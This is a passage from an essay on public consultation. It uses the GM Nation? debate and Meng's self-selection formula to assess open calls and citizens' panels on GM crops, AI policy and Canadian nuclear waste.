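The formula holds exactly for any set of answers because it follows from the definition of a correlation. The average among those who answer differs from the population average by the covariance between answering and opinion, divided by f. That covariance equals r times the standard deviations of answering and opinion. Since each person either answers or doesn't, the standard deviation of answering is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing the covariance by f gives Meng's expression.

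In 2003 the United Kingdom had about 47 million people aged 16 or over, so f was about 0.0008 and the middle term was about 35. If half the public opposed GM crops, σ was 0.5. Even if r was only 0.01, which most researchers would consider negligible, the error would be 0.01 × 35 × 0.5, or nearly 18 percentage points. About 68 per cent of the questionnaires would then show opposition, compared with 50 per cent of the public.

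A correlation of 0.01 means that about 11 in every 10,000 opponents filled in the form, compared with about 5 in every 10,000 of everyone else. It is plausible that opponents were roughly twice as likely to respond.

A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to Meng's error gives n = f/((1 − f) × r²), which is about eight. Under these assumptions, the 36,553 questionnaires contained as much information about the public's average opinion as eight answers from people picked at random.

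More publicity would have reduced the error only if it had reached the indifferent more than the committed. If an advertising campaign had doubled the number of replies from both opponents and everyone else, there would have been 73,000 questionnaires, still with 68 per cent opposed. In Meng's formula, f would have doubled, but r would also have risen, and the two changes would have cancelled out.

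The value of 0.01 is an assumption, but the survey can be used to check it. On benefits to developing countries, the questionnaires and the survey differ by 43 points. If the survey was right, r was about −0.025 on that item, and the questionnaires were as informative as one or two answers from randomly chosen people. On long-term health effects, the gap was only 8 points, and the questionnaires were as informative as about 20 such answers. These figures are rough because the survey could itself be wrong by a few points, but they suggest that 0.01 is about the right size.

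Giving more weight to under-represented groups, as pollsters often do with a lopsided sample, would have changed the questionnaire results little. Women made up 54 per cent of respondents and 51 per cent of the population, so the balance of the sexes was already close. People in south-west England were heavily over-represented, with 22 per cent of the replies and 8 per cent of the population, but respondents were hostile to GM in every region. In East Anglia, the most favourable English region, 14 per cent of respondents were happy to eat GM food, half the figure for the whole of Britain in the survey. Reweighting the regions therefore could not have brought the questionnaire results into line with the survey. The people who answered differed from their neighbours of the same age and sex in how much they cared about GM.

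The GM industry's trade body had another explanation. It claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of the questionnaires, and that a statistical technique called cluster analysis proved it. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this, as McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald. The official report had used cluster analysis to sort 47 per cent of respondents into a group "implacably opposed" to GM and 32 per cent into one "somewhat opposed". The industry probably got its figure by adding these together, which gives 79 per cent. But cluster analysis only groups people who gave similar answers, so it can't show whether anybody told them what to write.

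The organisers looked for copied text in 200 of the written comments and found three people who had submitted the same list of questions. This is good evidence that there weren't many form letters. It doesn't rule out campaigners urging their supporters to respond in their own words, which is likely and legitimate. Whether opponents took part because a group had emailed them or because they had seen a poster doesn't affect the accuracy of the result.

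### How the recruited groups changed their minds

The 77 recruited people filled in the questionnaire at their first meeting and again at their second. Between the meetings they read the official material, looked for their own information and kept diaries. Most had no fixed position at the start, and they were less certain than people in the open debate.

After two weeks, the participants worried more about the risks, and hardly anyone was confident about the long-term effects on health. They also became more convinced of some benefits, especially in medicine. They generally preferred to wait before letting farmers grow GM crops, whereas just over half of those who answered the open questionnaire wanted to rule the crops out for good.

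The organisers concluded that the more people engage with GM, the harder their attitudes become. The open questionnaires are weak evidence for this, since people who already opposed GM had more reason to get involved. The respondents with no fixed position took the least part in the debate and were the most likely to say it had changed their views. The recruited groups are better evidence, because the same people answered before and after studying GM. But they had only 77 members, and no similar group answered twice without studying GM in between. The recruited participants also chose much of their own reading, so the result depends partly on what newspapers and websites published that summer.

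The organisers originally treated these groups as a check on whether the open debate reflected the wider public. The psychologists Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend objected in a letter to Nature, and the organisers later played the claim down. Someone who has spent two weeks reading about GM no longer represents people who have not. The groups can suggest what the public might think if it studied the subject, while a survey measures what it thinks now, and ministers may reasonably want both. The evaluators were unhappy with how the organisers had combined their evidence. They called the final report "over-hasty and under-resourced" and its analysis methodologically worrying, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*.

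### What happened to GM crops

Beckett announced the government's decision on 9 March 2004. Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU if farmers managed them as in the trials. It would accept one GM maize in principle, provided that farmers grew it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment, and that the company monitored changes in farmers' use of weedkillers on ordinary maize. The ordinary maize in the trials had been sprayed with atrazine, which the EU was about to phase out, so the GM maize might compare less well in future.

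Beckett said in her statement that the debate had shown that most people wanted a cautious approach to GM, with strong regulation and clear labelling. GMWatch, which published the statement with its own remarks in brackets, objected that a majority had rejected GM crops in any circumstances. That was true of the questionnaires, but Beckett's description fits the survey better.

Bayer, which owned the maize, gave it up on 31 March. The company said the conditions and further delay would make the variety, already several years old, uneconomic. British farmers have not grown a GM crop commercially since, although they feed their animals imported GM soya.

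The details of the government's decision suggest that it was based on the farm trials rather than on public opposition to GM crops. In the trials, GM beet and oilseed rape had proved worse for wildlife than the ordinary crops, and GM maize had proved better. Beckett rejected the beet and oilseed rape and accepted the maize. People in the debate had not distinguished between the three crops, and a minister who was following the questionnaires would have rejected them all. The trial results were not a foregone conclusion. During the debate, the New Statesman (2003) reported that people widely expected the trials to favour GM and give ministers grounds for approval.

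European rules also limited what Britain could do. EU countries decided jointly which GM crops farmers could grow, and they had approved no new ones since October 1998 because several countries were blocking them. The maize already had EU approval until October 2006, so Britain could ask for conditions but could not ban it just because of a national debate.

British supermarkets kept GM ingredients out of their own-brand foods, and the government's economic study concluded that retailers' policies and public attitudes would limit any benefit to farmers in the short term. Farmers had little reason to plant a crop that might be hard to sell. The public therefore influenced the fate of GM crops mostly as shoppers, years before *GM Nation?* began.

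Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence to be minor and could see no clear effect of its results on the policy, though it may have had an indirect effect. Beckett promised rules to keep GM and ordinary crops apart. She also said she would consult on compensating non-GM farmers who lost money through no fault of their own, and that the GM industry would have to pay for any scheme. Participants had worried about contamination, and such rules made GM crops less attractive to sell. But the biotechnology commission had also recommended such rules, so ministers might well have adopted them anyway.

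In the survey, 59 per cent of people agreed that the debate would make no difference because the government had already made up its mind. Even so, 77 per cent thought such debates would be useful for other new developments in science and technology, as Pidgeon reported in 2004.

Gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, has since reopened the debate. In 2021 the environment department held an open call on whether to regulate some gene-edited organisms less strictly than GM ones. Nearly nine in ten of the individuals who answered, and most of the businesses, wanted to keep the stricter rules. The government relaxed them anyway, through a law for England that Parliament passed in 2023. Since November 2025, companies in England have been able to seek approval for "precision-bred" plants without going through the full GM process. These are plants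 whose genetic changes could also have come from traditional breeding. Scotland and Wales have not made the same change.

After *GM Nation?*, ministers could reasonably argue that the people who answered in 2021 had selected themselves. The argument is also convenient, because it applies to every open call, even those with accurate results. A government that relies on an open call alone can quote the answers or dismiss them as unrepresentative, depending on whether it likes them.

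### Open calls on AI

Governments have since used the same method for AI, and three recent calls each drew between 10,000 and 12,000 responses:

| Open call | When people could answer | Responses | How the government reported them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, on AI and copyright | December 2024 to February 2025 | About 11,500 | The share who preferred each option, with a summary of their arguments |
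| US, on the AI Action Plan | February to March 2025 | 10,068 | Publication of the comments themselves |
| Canada, on its AI strategy | October 2025 | About 11,300 | A summary of themes, prepared with language models |

The British call was about whether companies may train AI on copyrighted books, music and pictures without permission. The government offered four options and said it preferred the one that would let companies use the material unless its owner had opted out. Of those who answered the online survey, 3 per cent chose this option and 88 per cent wanted companies to obtain a licence in every case.

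Writers, musicians and artists had much at stake and strong organisations behind them, while most people had little reason to answer a long document about copyright law. The 88 per cent figure is therefore no better a measure of British opinion than the GM questionnaires were. But it shows that the people whose work was at issue overwhelmingly rejected the proposal, which matters because an opt-out system works only if creators can and will use it.

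In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The open call was only one of several pressures on ministers. Famous musicians had campaigned against the plan, newspapers had run coordinated front pages, and the House of Lords had repeatedly voted for stronger protection. The responses gave these opponents a striking number to quote, but nobody can say whether ministers would have changed position without it. The contrast with gene editing in 2021 suggests that a lopsided result has more effect when powerful organisations outside the consultation want the same thing.

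In the American call, by contrast, companies and trade associations sent detailed proposals, and thousands of individuals also wrote, many to object to the use of copyrighted work. The White House published all the responses, more than 18,000 pages, but gave no count of how many people supported each position. Outside groups used language models to sort the responses.

The *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 promised faster permits for data centres and less regulation, much as the industry had asked, and did not address copyright. On the same day, President Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. But companies may have had little influence on the general direction, because the administration had already committed to American dominance in AI before it asked for comments. Because there was no tally of the comments, individuals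 could not show that the government had gone against what most of them wanted.

Canada's industry ministry used language models from several companies, among them Cohere and OpenAI, to sort tens of thousands of written answers into themes. Software can process every answer in hours. In 2003 people had to read the written answers to *GM Nation?*, so the organisers analysed those on only 2,045 questionnaires. The British government has built a similar tool, called Consult, and first used it on a live consultation in 2025, sorting about 2,000 responses on cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Officials checked the results.

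Such software might improve open calls, which are more useful for collecting arguments than for measuring opinion. One person may point out a problem that no official had considered, and a program that reads every answer could find it. A program that looks for common themes could just as easily miss it, so officials would need to have the program report unusual points as well as frequent ones. Canada's analysis also involved a conflict of interest, because some of the companies whose models sorted the answers had a stake in the strategy. Publishing the answers, with personal details removed, would let outsiders repeat the analysis with other tools.

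Even a perfect summary of 11,300 self-selected responses would describe only what those people think. Judging by *GM Nation?*, the remedy is to put the same questions to a representative sample at the same time. The 2003 survey was not part of the debate's original design, and its results arrived after the organisers had drawn their conclusions. With earlier results, they could have reported both unease and indecision. A survey of this size would be a small expense for a national AI strategy.

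AI also weakens the assumption, still reasonable in 2003, that each response came from a person who had put some effort into it. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to an American regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Many used the names of real people without their knowledge. Those comments were fairly easy to detect because so many repeated the same text. A language model can now word each comment differently, so the GM organisers' check, which looked for identical passages in 200 answers, would now find little. Officials can verify identities, but this discourages some genuine respondents and doesn't stop real people from sending in comments written by a campaign's software.

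## What citizens' panels conclude once informed

Open calls mostly attract people who already care about the subject, and many of them learn nothing new before they answer. Citizens' panels are meant to avoid both problems by recruiting their members and having them spend several days on the subject. Panels in many countries have considered GM food, and a few organisers have recently used them for AI.

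### How a Danish consensus conference works

Most early panels on GM food copied a design from the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament. The Board held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, describe the usual steps:

1. A committee defines the subject, chooses speakers for the preparatory sessions and draws up a list of experts. The Board generally allows about a year for the whole project.
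2. The organisers advertise in the press and choose about 15 lay people from those who apply.
3. The panel spends two weekends learning about the subject. By the end of the second, its members have written their questions and picked the experts they want to hear.
4. The members question these experts for two days in front of an audience, which usually includes journalists and interested groups.
5. The members withdraw for about 24 hours to write their report, which goes to parliament and the press.

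According to Goodin and Dryzek's *Deliberative Impacts* (2006), the Board then organised local debates. Under its guidelines, panels were to seek the widest possible agreement and record minority opinions only where members differed greatly.

The lay members decide what to ask and what to conclude, but the committee can influence their report by choosing the conference topic and the experts on the list.

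Fifteen people are too few to measure public opinion. If the public were evenly divided and the organisers drew 15 people purely by lottery, one side would have a majority of at least two to one about 30 per cent of the time. Members of Danish panels had also first answered an advertisement, so they were not a random sample of the public. A single panel's verdict is therefore weak evidence of what an informed public would think, though similar verdicts from panels in several countries are better evidence.

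### GM food panels in six countries

Other countries had held at least 19 consensus conferences by the end of 1999, ten of them about GM organisms in food and farming. Marris and Joly think officials adopted the format because their usual procedures had failed to settle the dispute over GM food. Farmers abroad were already growing GM crops on a large scale by then, so these panels came much later in the technology's development than Denmark's 1987 panel.

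In *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (2009), Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues compared GM food panels in France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland. They call an outlook "Promethean" if it is confident about technology and growth, and "precautionary" if it puts more weight on avoiding harm that nobody can yet rule out. Although the panels met in varied circumstances, their recommendations were almost always more precautionary than the outlook common among those who governed.

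The French panel of June 1998 shows what this meant in detail. Its members questioned 27 experts, then spent 20 hours overnight writing their report. Many observers summed it up as "yes, but". The panel did not oppose GM crops as such, but asked for:

- reliable labels, and the separation of GM from ordinary products all along the food chain
- representatives of society within the regulatory system
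- laws to establish who is liable if harm appears later
- more public research on ecological risks
- more state funding for public research in general
- an end to the use of antibiotic marker genes, which help laboratories find the cells that have taken up new DNA but might spread resistance to antibiotics.

Part of the panel also thought a moratorium advisable until these conditions were met.

A British panel in 1994 gave plant biotechnology qualified support. An Australian panel in 1999 wanted no new commercial releases until the government had improved labelling and regulation.

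A panel's conclusions can be "more precautionary" than government policy and still differ from it only slightly. Seven months before the French panel reported, the government had promised better labelling and a more open expert committee, and Marris and Joly found most of the panel's requests very similar to that announcement. The panel and the government disagreed most clearly over marker genes, which ministers considered a minor risk. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament who organised the conference, contradicted the panel on only two points in his own report. He would have allowed some marker genes, case by case, and he wanted any citizens' commission to be separate from the expert committee.

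Dryzek and colleagues think there are good structural reasons for the gap between panels and governments. The French case suggests some of them. The European Commission was pressing France to approve GM varieties, and officials worried that the United States would complain to the World Trade Organization. The panel's members faced neither pressure. Ministers responsible for trade, jobs and growth will probably feel similar pressure over AI, so this gap is likely to recur.

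The authors argue that panels and governments can agree where politicians believe that environmental protection and economic growth support each other, as in Denmark. In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker studied GM food panels in Denmark, France and the United States and also found that the potential of such panels varies a great deal with the political system.

Comparing panels with governments doesn't show that learning about GM food made anybody more cautious, because the wider public was also more cautious than many governments. In Britain in 2003, nearly three times as many people opposed GM food as supported it, and most of them had never studied the subject. A panel of ordinary people might have been more cautious than government ministers before it heard from any experts.

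### Seventeen British dialogues

GM food was an unusually bitter subject, so panels on other technologies are a useful comparison. *The Future of Science Governance* (Chilvers and Macnaghten, 2011) reviewed 17 public dialogues that Sciencewise, a British government-funded programme, had supported since 2005. Their subjects included stem cells, nanotechnology, police use of DNA and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). Their methods ranged from citizens' juries to one-day workshops and online consultation.

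Participants were generally positive about science, and even excited by it. They expected new cures, cleaner energy and better ways to protect the environment. But the same reservations came up on very different subjects. The two researchers returned to the material in a later article, Macnaghten and Chilvers (2014), in *The future of science governance*, where they grouped the concerns under five headings:

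- **Purpose.** People wanted to know who would gain from the research and whether it was necessary. They were readier to accept stem cell research for incurable diseases than for cosmetic treatments.
- **Trust.** People tended to trust scientists' motives more than those of government or industry. They distrusted government most where it seemed close to industry, as in agricultural biotechnology.
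- **Inclusion.** People felt shut out of decisions about what science to fund. A woman in the dialogue on synthetic biology asked, "How can I stop a whole team of scientists doing something?"
- **Speed and direction.** People worried that research was moving faster than ethical and regulatory oversight, and that nobody had properly considered where it was going.
- **Fairness.** People expected the rich to get the benefits of nanotechnology, and feared that the police DNA database would be used against ethnic minorities.

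Health research was the main exception on trust. Participants in the dialogues on stem cells and embryos mostly trusted the regulators and believed the government had good intentions.

Concern about speed is the most relevant to frontier AI, but it is easy to overinterpret. Participants in the stem cell dialogue asked whether pressure for results was rushing applications, and people discussing synthetic biology worried about speeding up natural processes. They wanted oversight to keep up with research, which a government could achieve by strengthening the regulator or by slowing research. Chilvers and Macnaghten also cite a national survey in which fewer people worried about the speed of science in 2008 than in 2000. The worry may come up more easily in a long discussion than in a questionnaire.

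The 2011 review found little sign that institutions had responded to concerns about speed or purpose, although they had done more about inclusion. For the later article, the researchers interviewed 40 senior figures in British science policy and described the institutional response to all five concerns as "highly partial".

A review by Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, also found consistent views across the exercises that the research councils had commissioned since 2003. This agreement is encouraging, but both reviews covered exercises from the same country and period, run by the same small group of professional facilitators. Both were also based on interpretations of written reports of conversations, so they can show that a concern recurred but not what share of people held it.

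### Do panels reject technologies or set conditions?

Citizens' panels typically set out the conditions under which a technology could go ahead. Most of those conditions concern the institutions around the technology, such as who regulates it and who pays for damage. Before the French conference on GM crops, biotechnology companies feared that the panel would come out against the crops, and campaigners hoped that it would. Marris and Joly point out that, based on earlier panels, both groups should have expected neither a yes nor a no.

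This habit made the format attractive to officials. The civil servants behind the French conference were reassured that debates in other countries had stayed under control. A government that expects a panel to ask for conditions can hold one with little risk to its main policy.

Conditions can still stop a product. The French request on marker genes would have ruled out some GM plants, and Bayer abandoned its GM maize in 2004 partly because of conditions the British government had attached. Early Danish conferences went further on particular uses. According to Goodin and Dryzek, they influenced parliament's decisions to ban the irradiation of food, except dry spices, and to exclude GM animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme.

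Panels also reject whole projects when the question they are given allows it. In 2016, two-thirds of a South Australian citizens' jury opposed importing other countries' nuclear waste under any circumstances. The jury was considering a single proposal that the state could decline, whereas the French panel was considering a whole branch of agriculture.

The question a panel is asked therefore explains part of the pattern. Seven of the 17 British dialogues started from a fixed policy goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, and asked people how to reach it. Participants had no natural opportunity to reject the goal. A divided group can also agree more easily on conditions. For example, someone who dislikes GM food and someone who wants to grow it can both support accurate labels.

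### How much the organisers shape the result

The French conference shows how the choice of experts can affect a panel's report. Several speakers, including scientists, urged the panel to recommend a moratorium, and Marris and Joly think this probably encouraged some members to do so. The report contained nothing about patents on genes, probably because they received little attention at the conference, although they were central to the GM dispute in many other countries.

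The organisers had kept tight control. They put four scientists and three social scientists on the steering committee and no interested parties, contrary to Danish advice. They told the speakers at the preparatory weekends which themes to cover, and supplied a list of experts from Le Déaut's own inquiry. They feared campaign groups would plant members if they advertised for panellists, so they had a marketing agency recruit the panel. Several environmental groups refused to take part, partly because they thought most of the people in charge favoured GM crops.

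The panel was nevertheless hard to steer. Its members interrupted their teachers and the experts and brought them back to the points the panel considered important, which prompted the headline "Citizens discourteous in the face of specialists". They did not take up the industry's argument that the world needed GM crops to feed the poor, and wrote of a gap between companies' publicity and reality. Marris and Joly conclude that the organisers and the campaigners were both wrong to expect the panel to be easy to manipulate.

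The organisers seem to have had more power over which subjects came up than over what people thought of them. Some critics consider this power over the agenda decisive. Marris and Joly cite the researcher Les Levidow, who argued that the British panel of 1994 "technologized" democracy when it was supposed to democratise technology. Levidow (2009) later asked why anyone should assume that state-sponsored exercises will promote democracy.

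Chilvers and Macnaghten list other weaknesses of small discussion groups. Discussion can obscure minority views, and a schedule full of presentations and videos leaves participants little time to think in their own terms. Organisers also tend to choose people with no connection to the subject, who have no interest to defend but lack the knowledge of, say, a farmer who has grown the crop. Officials may also find such people easier to manage.

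A good test of these criticisms would give two panels the same question but different experts and briefing papers. If the panels reached the same conclusions, the organisers' choices would matter less than critics fear. Such tests are rare, probably because even one panel is expensive. Without them, the best precaution is to have opponents and supporters agree on the speakers beforehand.

### When information made people more favourable

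Learning about a technology can make people more favourable or more hostile to it, contrary to the deficit model's claim that it always makes them more favourable. In 2007 the British regulator of embryo research held a dialogue on whether scientists should be allowed to put human DNA into animal eggs to study disease. Many participants found the idea repellent at first, but most grew more comfortable once they learned what the research involved and what it was for. The recruited groups in *GM Nation?* became more worried about the risks but also more convinced of some of the benefits. In 2017 a South Korean panel became more supportive of finishing two half-built nuclear reactors.

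The purpose of the technology probably explains much of this. People who learn about embryo research may discover a specific medical use. People who learn about GM food hear about benefits that go mainly to farmers and companies, and about uncertainties in the food they eat. A panel on AI might therefore become more favourable to software that finds tumours and less favourable to software that screens job applicants, even with the same members and facilitators.

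### Four citizens' panels on AI

Public bodies, universities and charities have begun to hold citizens' panels on AI. AI companies have run forums of their own, but outside organisers have less to gain from a particular answer. Four of their panels had rather different questions:

| Panel | Sponsor | Question | Size | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, UK, autumn 2023 | Connected by Data, a non-profit group | What should happen next on AI, after a week of public events around the government's AI Safety Summit? | 11 | A global body to govern AI, a say for citizens in British decisions, and training for workers |
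| Belgium, February to May 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | What future should AI have in the EU? | 60 | AI that helps workers without replacing them, with more attention to the environment and deepfakes |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | AI Center of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, with the University of Geneva | Which issues does AI raise, and what should society and politicians do? | 40 | A federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, labels for human-made work, and independent audits |
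| Snohomish County, Washington State, May and June 2026 | Civic Genius, a non-profit group, with the county council's support | How should the county government use AI? | 40 at the start | Human final decisions, disclosure when staff or phone systems use AI, and an oversight board |

All four fit the older pattern. None called for a general ban on AI, and most of their demands concerned who should control it, who should be responsible for it and what people should know about its use.

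The Belgian panel came closest to a general discussion of AI. The organisers drew 60 people from 16,000 invitations (Agence Europe, *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the meetings, explains in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that members wrote a vision of what was and was not desirable, in nine key messages, instead of a list of recommendations. The first message was that AI should assist people at work and not replace them (summarised in *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, 2024).

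A government can adopt or refuse a specific proposal more easily than a vision. The timing also made it harder for the panel to have influence, because it first met in February, after EU negotiators had settled the main content of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in December 2023. Press Club Brussels reported that the members' concerns differed from the content of the Act, notably on the environment and deepfakes. The Act requires labels on deepfakes, which the panel apparently considered insufficient.

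#### French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full information about who took part in the Swiss assembly. The organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted towards people from groups with too few volunteers.

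| | Survey respondents (734) | Available volunteers (177) | Participants (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the right politically (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than the other respondents. The lottery overcorrected for education and only partly corrected for political leaning. It couldn't correct for interest in the subject, since nine out of ten people hadn't answered the questionnaire. The organisers suspected that some people didn't answer because they felt they knew too little about AI.

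The survey also shows that demands for regulation and openness were popular before the assembly met. Among respondents, 37 per cent felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31 per cent felt negative. Seventy per cent wanted the authorities to regulate its development strictly, and 90 per cent wanted AI systems always to reveal that they were machines. The assembly turned these demands into 20 proposals, such as an independent body to audit AI systems and a label to certify that a person had made a picture or a text.

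In a questionnaire at the end, 39 participants reported that they had, on average, become more favourable to AI, a statistically significant shift. They still asked for more regulation. A government that hopes a panel will increase support for AI may therefore also face calls for new rules. The size of the effect is uncertain because participants reported their own change of mind and there was no comparison group of similar people who had not attended.

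Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but some of their proposals favoured EPFL, which was the organiser. They asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients, along with Apertus, a Swiss language model EPFL had helped to develop. The head of EPFL's AI Center had given the introductory talk, which covered Swiss AI projects, and he spoke again the next day. An independent organiser would have avoided doubt about whether he influenced the proposal. He may not have, since 57 per cent of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies.

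#### Snohomish County

The American assembly had a narrower task. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organisers posted 15,000 letters and 40 residents began work on 2 May. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29 members, so some of the 40 may have dropped out. Members received $500 each and free childcare, which helped bring in people who rarely attend public meetings. KNKX, a local radio station, was itself involved in the assembly. Its earlier reporting on officials' use of ChatGPT had helped prompt the assembly, and its reporter spoke to the members.

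Some members arrived wanting no AI in county government. Others, including a software engineer who used it daily, thought the county would fall behind without it. The members then learned that the county already used AI to help emergency operators decide what to ask callers and to read car number plates. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using AI.

Over three weekends, members of a civic assembly on a county's use of AI heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, and acted out scenes such as a heart patient's call to an unhelpful AI operator. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred a limit nearer 5 per cent. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that members also wanted pilot projects before wider use.

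Thirty-five recommendations received the 80 per cent of the vote needed to pass. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, received 79 per cent, one vote short of passing. The final report still listed proposals with between 50 and 80 per cent as having "broad support". A high threshold tends to favour demands that almost nobody opposes, such as disclosure, so the list of passed recommendations probably understates how much some members wanted to restrict AI.

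The assembly's scope mattered as much as its voting rule. Jessica Rhodes, who worked at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept returning to the set subject whenever someone raised the environmental effects of data centres. The organisers replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controlled. Rhodes and several others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them in an appendix. Members also didn't hear from any county employees, as the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

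Al Hleileh, a software executive who addressed the assembly, was struck by how different its members' questions were from those he usually heard from officials. They asked who would be accountable if an algorithm influenced a permit decision, and what would happen to their data if someone bought the supplier. He thought they could ask freely because they had "no institutional position to defend, no budget to protect". This may also explain why GM food panels were more cautious than their governments.

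### Has a panel considered slowing or stopping frontier AI?

None of the four organisers asked members whether companies should slow or stop the training of more powerful models. No other citizens' panel appears to have been asked this, although a small local one could easily have escaped notice.

One member in Snohomish, Hillary Moralez, told KNKX that she had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but had come to understand that this was "completely not an option". She also came to see how AI could help with translation. Her change of view may not show that deliberation moderates opposition to AI. A county council can't stop frontier AI, and its question was how to use the technology, so she may have just accepted the limits of the task.

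The Swiss assembly is better evidence, because its members chose their own issues and could have proposed a slowdown. In a survey beforehand, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members wrote in their preamble that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", and they wanted limits on its power to make decisions by itself. Yet they called on politicians to act faster, and none of their 20 proposals would slow AI development. People in the British dialogues also wanted oversight to keep up with science.

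The Swiss members did not call for a pause, but this does not show that they opposed one. Nobody proposed a pause to them or presented the arguments for and against it, and the French panel, which said nothing about patents, shows how little an omission may mean. The Swiss members may also have thought it pointless to ask Swiss authorities for something that depends mainly on American and Chinese companies.

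Some proposed panels would come closer to asking whether AI development should be paused. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore suggests a worldwide consultation on what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it, followed by national assemblies and a global one. Citizens could respond by calling for a pause, but they would be more likely to consider one seriously if the organisers asked about it directly.

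Panels' tendency to accept a technology on conditions is therefore untested on frontier AI. The GM panels suggest that members might support a pause until companies or governments had met certain requirements, as part of the French panel did. But those panels judged crops that already existed and that a government could approve one at a time. A panel on frontier AI would have to judge models that nobody has built yet and decide whether a pause in one country would help if others carried on.

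## When the industry runs the consultation: Canadian nuclear waste and AI companies

AI companies have also begun to ask the public how their products should behave. The company, which has the most at stake, chooses the questions, pays for the work and interprets the answers. One advantage is that it can act on the answers at once, whereas the Swiss assembly on AI could only pass its proposals to politicians. But the company can also get a convenient result without falsifying anything, by asking only about things it is willing to change and by deciding what people meant when they answer in general terms.

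Canada used this arrangement for nuclear waste between 2002 and 2005, and researchers have argued ever since about whether the public changed anything.

### The Seaborn panel

In 1978 the governments of Canada and Ontario told Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that also designed reactors, to work out how to bury used nuclear fuel. AECL proposed putting it in sealed containers 500 to 1,000 metres deep in the rock of the Canadian Shield. Once workers had filled in the tunnels, nobody would need to look after the site.

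A federal panel of eight people, chaired by the former civil servant Blair Seaborn, began reviewing the proposal in 1989. It heard 531 speakers at hearings in 16 communities and reported in 1998. Probe International's *Backgrounder* (2000) reproduces the panel's summary. The panel found that AECL had, on balance, adequately demonstrated the technical safety of the idea for such an early stage, but not its safety "from a social perspective". It also found that the plan lacked the broad public support it considered essential.

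The "social perspective" described in *Insights from the Panel Review Process* (Seaborn, 1998) is a different way of reasoning about risk, not ignorance of it. Technically minded participants treated a detailed criticism of the design as something to fix before applying for a licence. Others concluded that if reputable scientists had found serious shortcomings, the concept itself was flawed. They cared more about whether anyone could undo an accident than about how unlikely it was. They distrusted computer models of events thousands of years away, and were uneasy that the design did not include indefinite monitoring or an easy way to retrieve the waste.

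The panel recommended a new agency at arm's length from AECL and the power companies. The waste producers would pay for it, but the federal government would appoint its board, which would represent the main interested groups. Seaborn said AECL and Ontario Hydro, the province's power company, carried "baggage" that limited public trust in them. The agency was to compare several options, because a choice of only one was "not a choice". Nobody was to look for a site until an option had broad support.

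### Parliament puts the waste owners in charge

Canada's *Nuclear Fuel Waste Act* (2002) followed the panel's advice on money and on comparing options, but not on who should be in control. It required the companies that owned the waste, chiefly Ontario Power Generation, to set up the agency themselves, and they created the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) that year. The NWMO's governing body appointed the advisory council that would comment on the organization's work.

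Parliament did put limits on what the owners could do:

- The NWMO had to study at least three methods: deep disposal based on AECL's concept, storage at the reactors, and storage at one central place.
- It had to compare their benefits, risks and costs, and take ethical and social considerations into account.
- It had to consult the general public, and Indigenous peoples in particular, on each approach and include a summary of their comments in its study.
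- It had three years to recommend one approach to the minister of natural resources.
- The minister had to send the study back if it fell significantly short of these requirements, and the cabinet would make the final choice.

The owners and AECL also had to pay a total of C$550 million into trust funds within ten days after the Act took effect, and more every year, so the NWMO couldn't postpone these payments by delaying a decision. But the cabinet could choose only from the approaches in the NWMO's study, which gave the organisation considerable power over the outcome.

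### What 462 citizens said

The best-known part of the study was a dialogue with 462 people in 12 cities between January and March 2004. The NWMO paid for it, and Canadian Policy Research Networks, a non-profit think-tank, ran it. The think-tank's report, *Responsible Action* (Watling, Maxwell and colleagues, 2004), gives the results.

A polling firm recruited the participants from 9,686 people it had telephoned. They roughly matched the population, though 57 per cent were men and 56 per cent supported nuclear energy, compared with 48 per cent support in a national poll for the industry's trade association. Each group of about 40 people met for one nine-hour day. They watched a short NWMO video and read a workbook that the think-tank and the NWMO had prepared together. Outside experts had checked the workbook for bias, and Seaborn had reviewed a draft.

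The workbook contained four short scenarios, arranged in two pairs. In one pair, participants considered whether Canadians should act now with the knowledge they have or leave more choice to their descendants. In the other, they considered whether people would have more confidence in a plan led by governments or in one with a large role for affected communities. Participants could combine the scenarios or invent their own.

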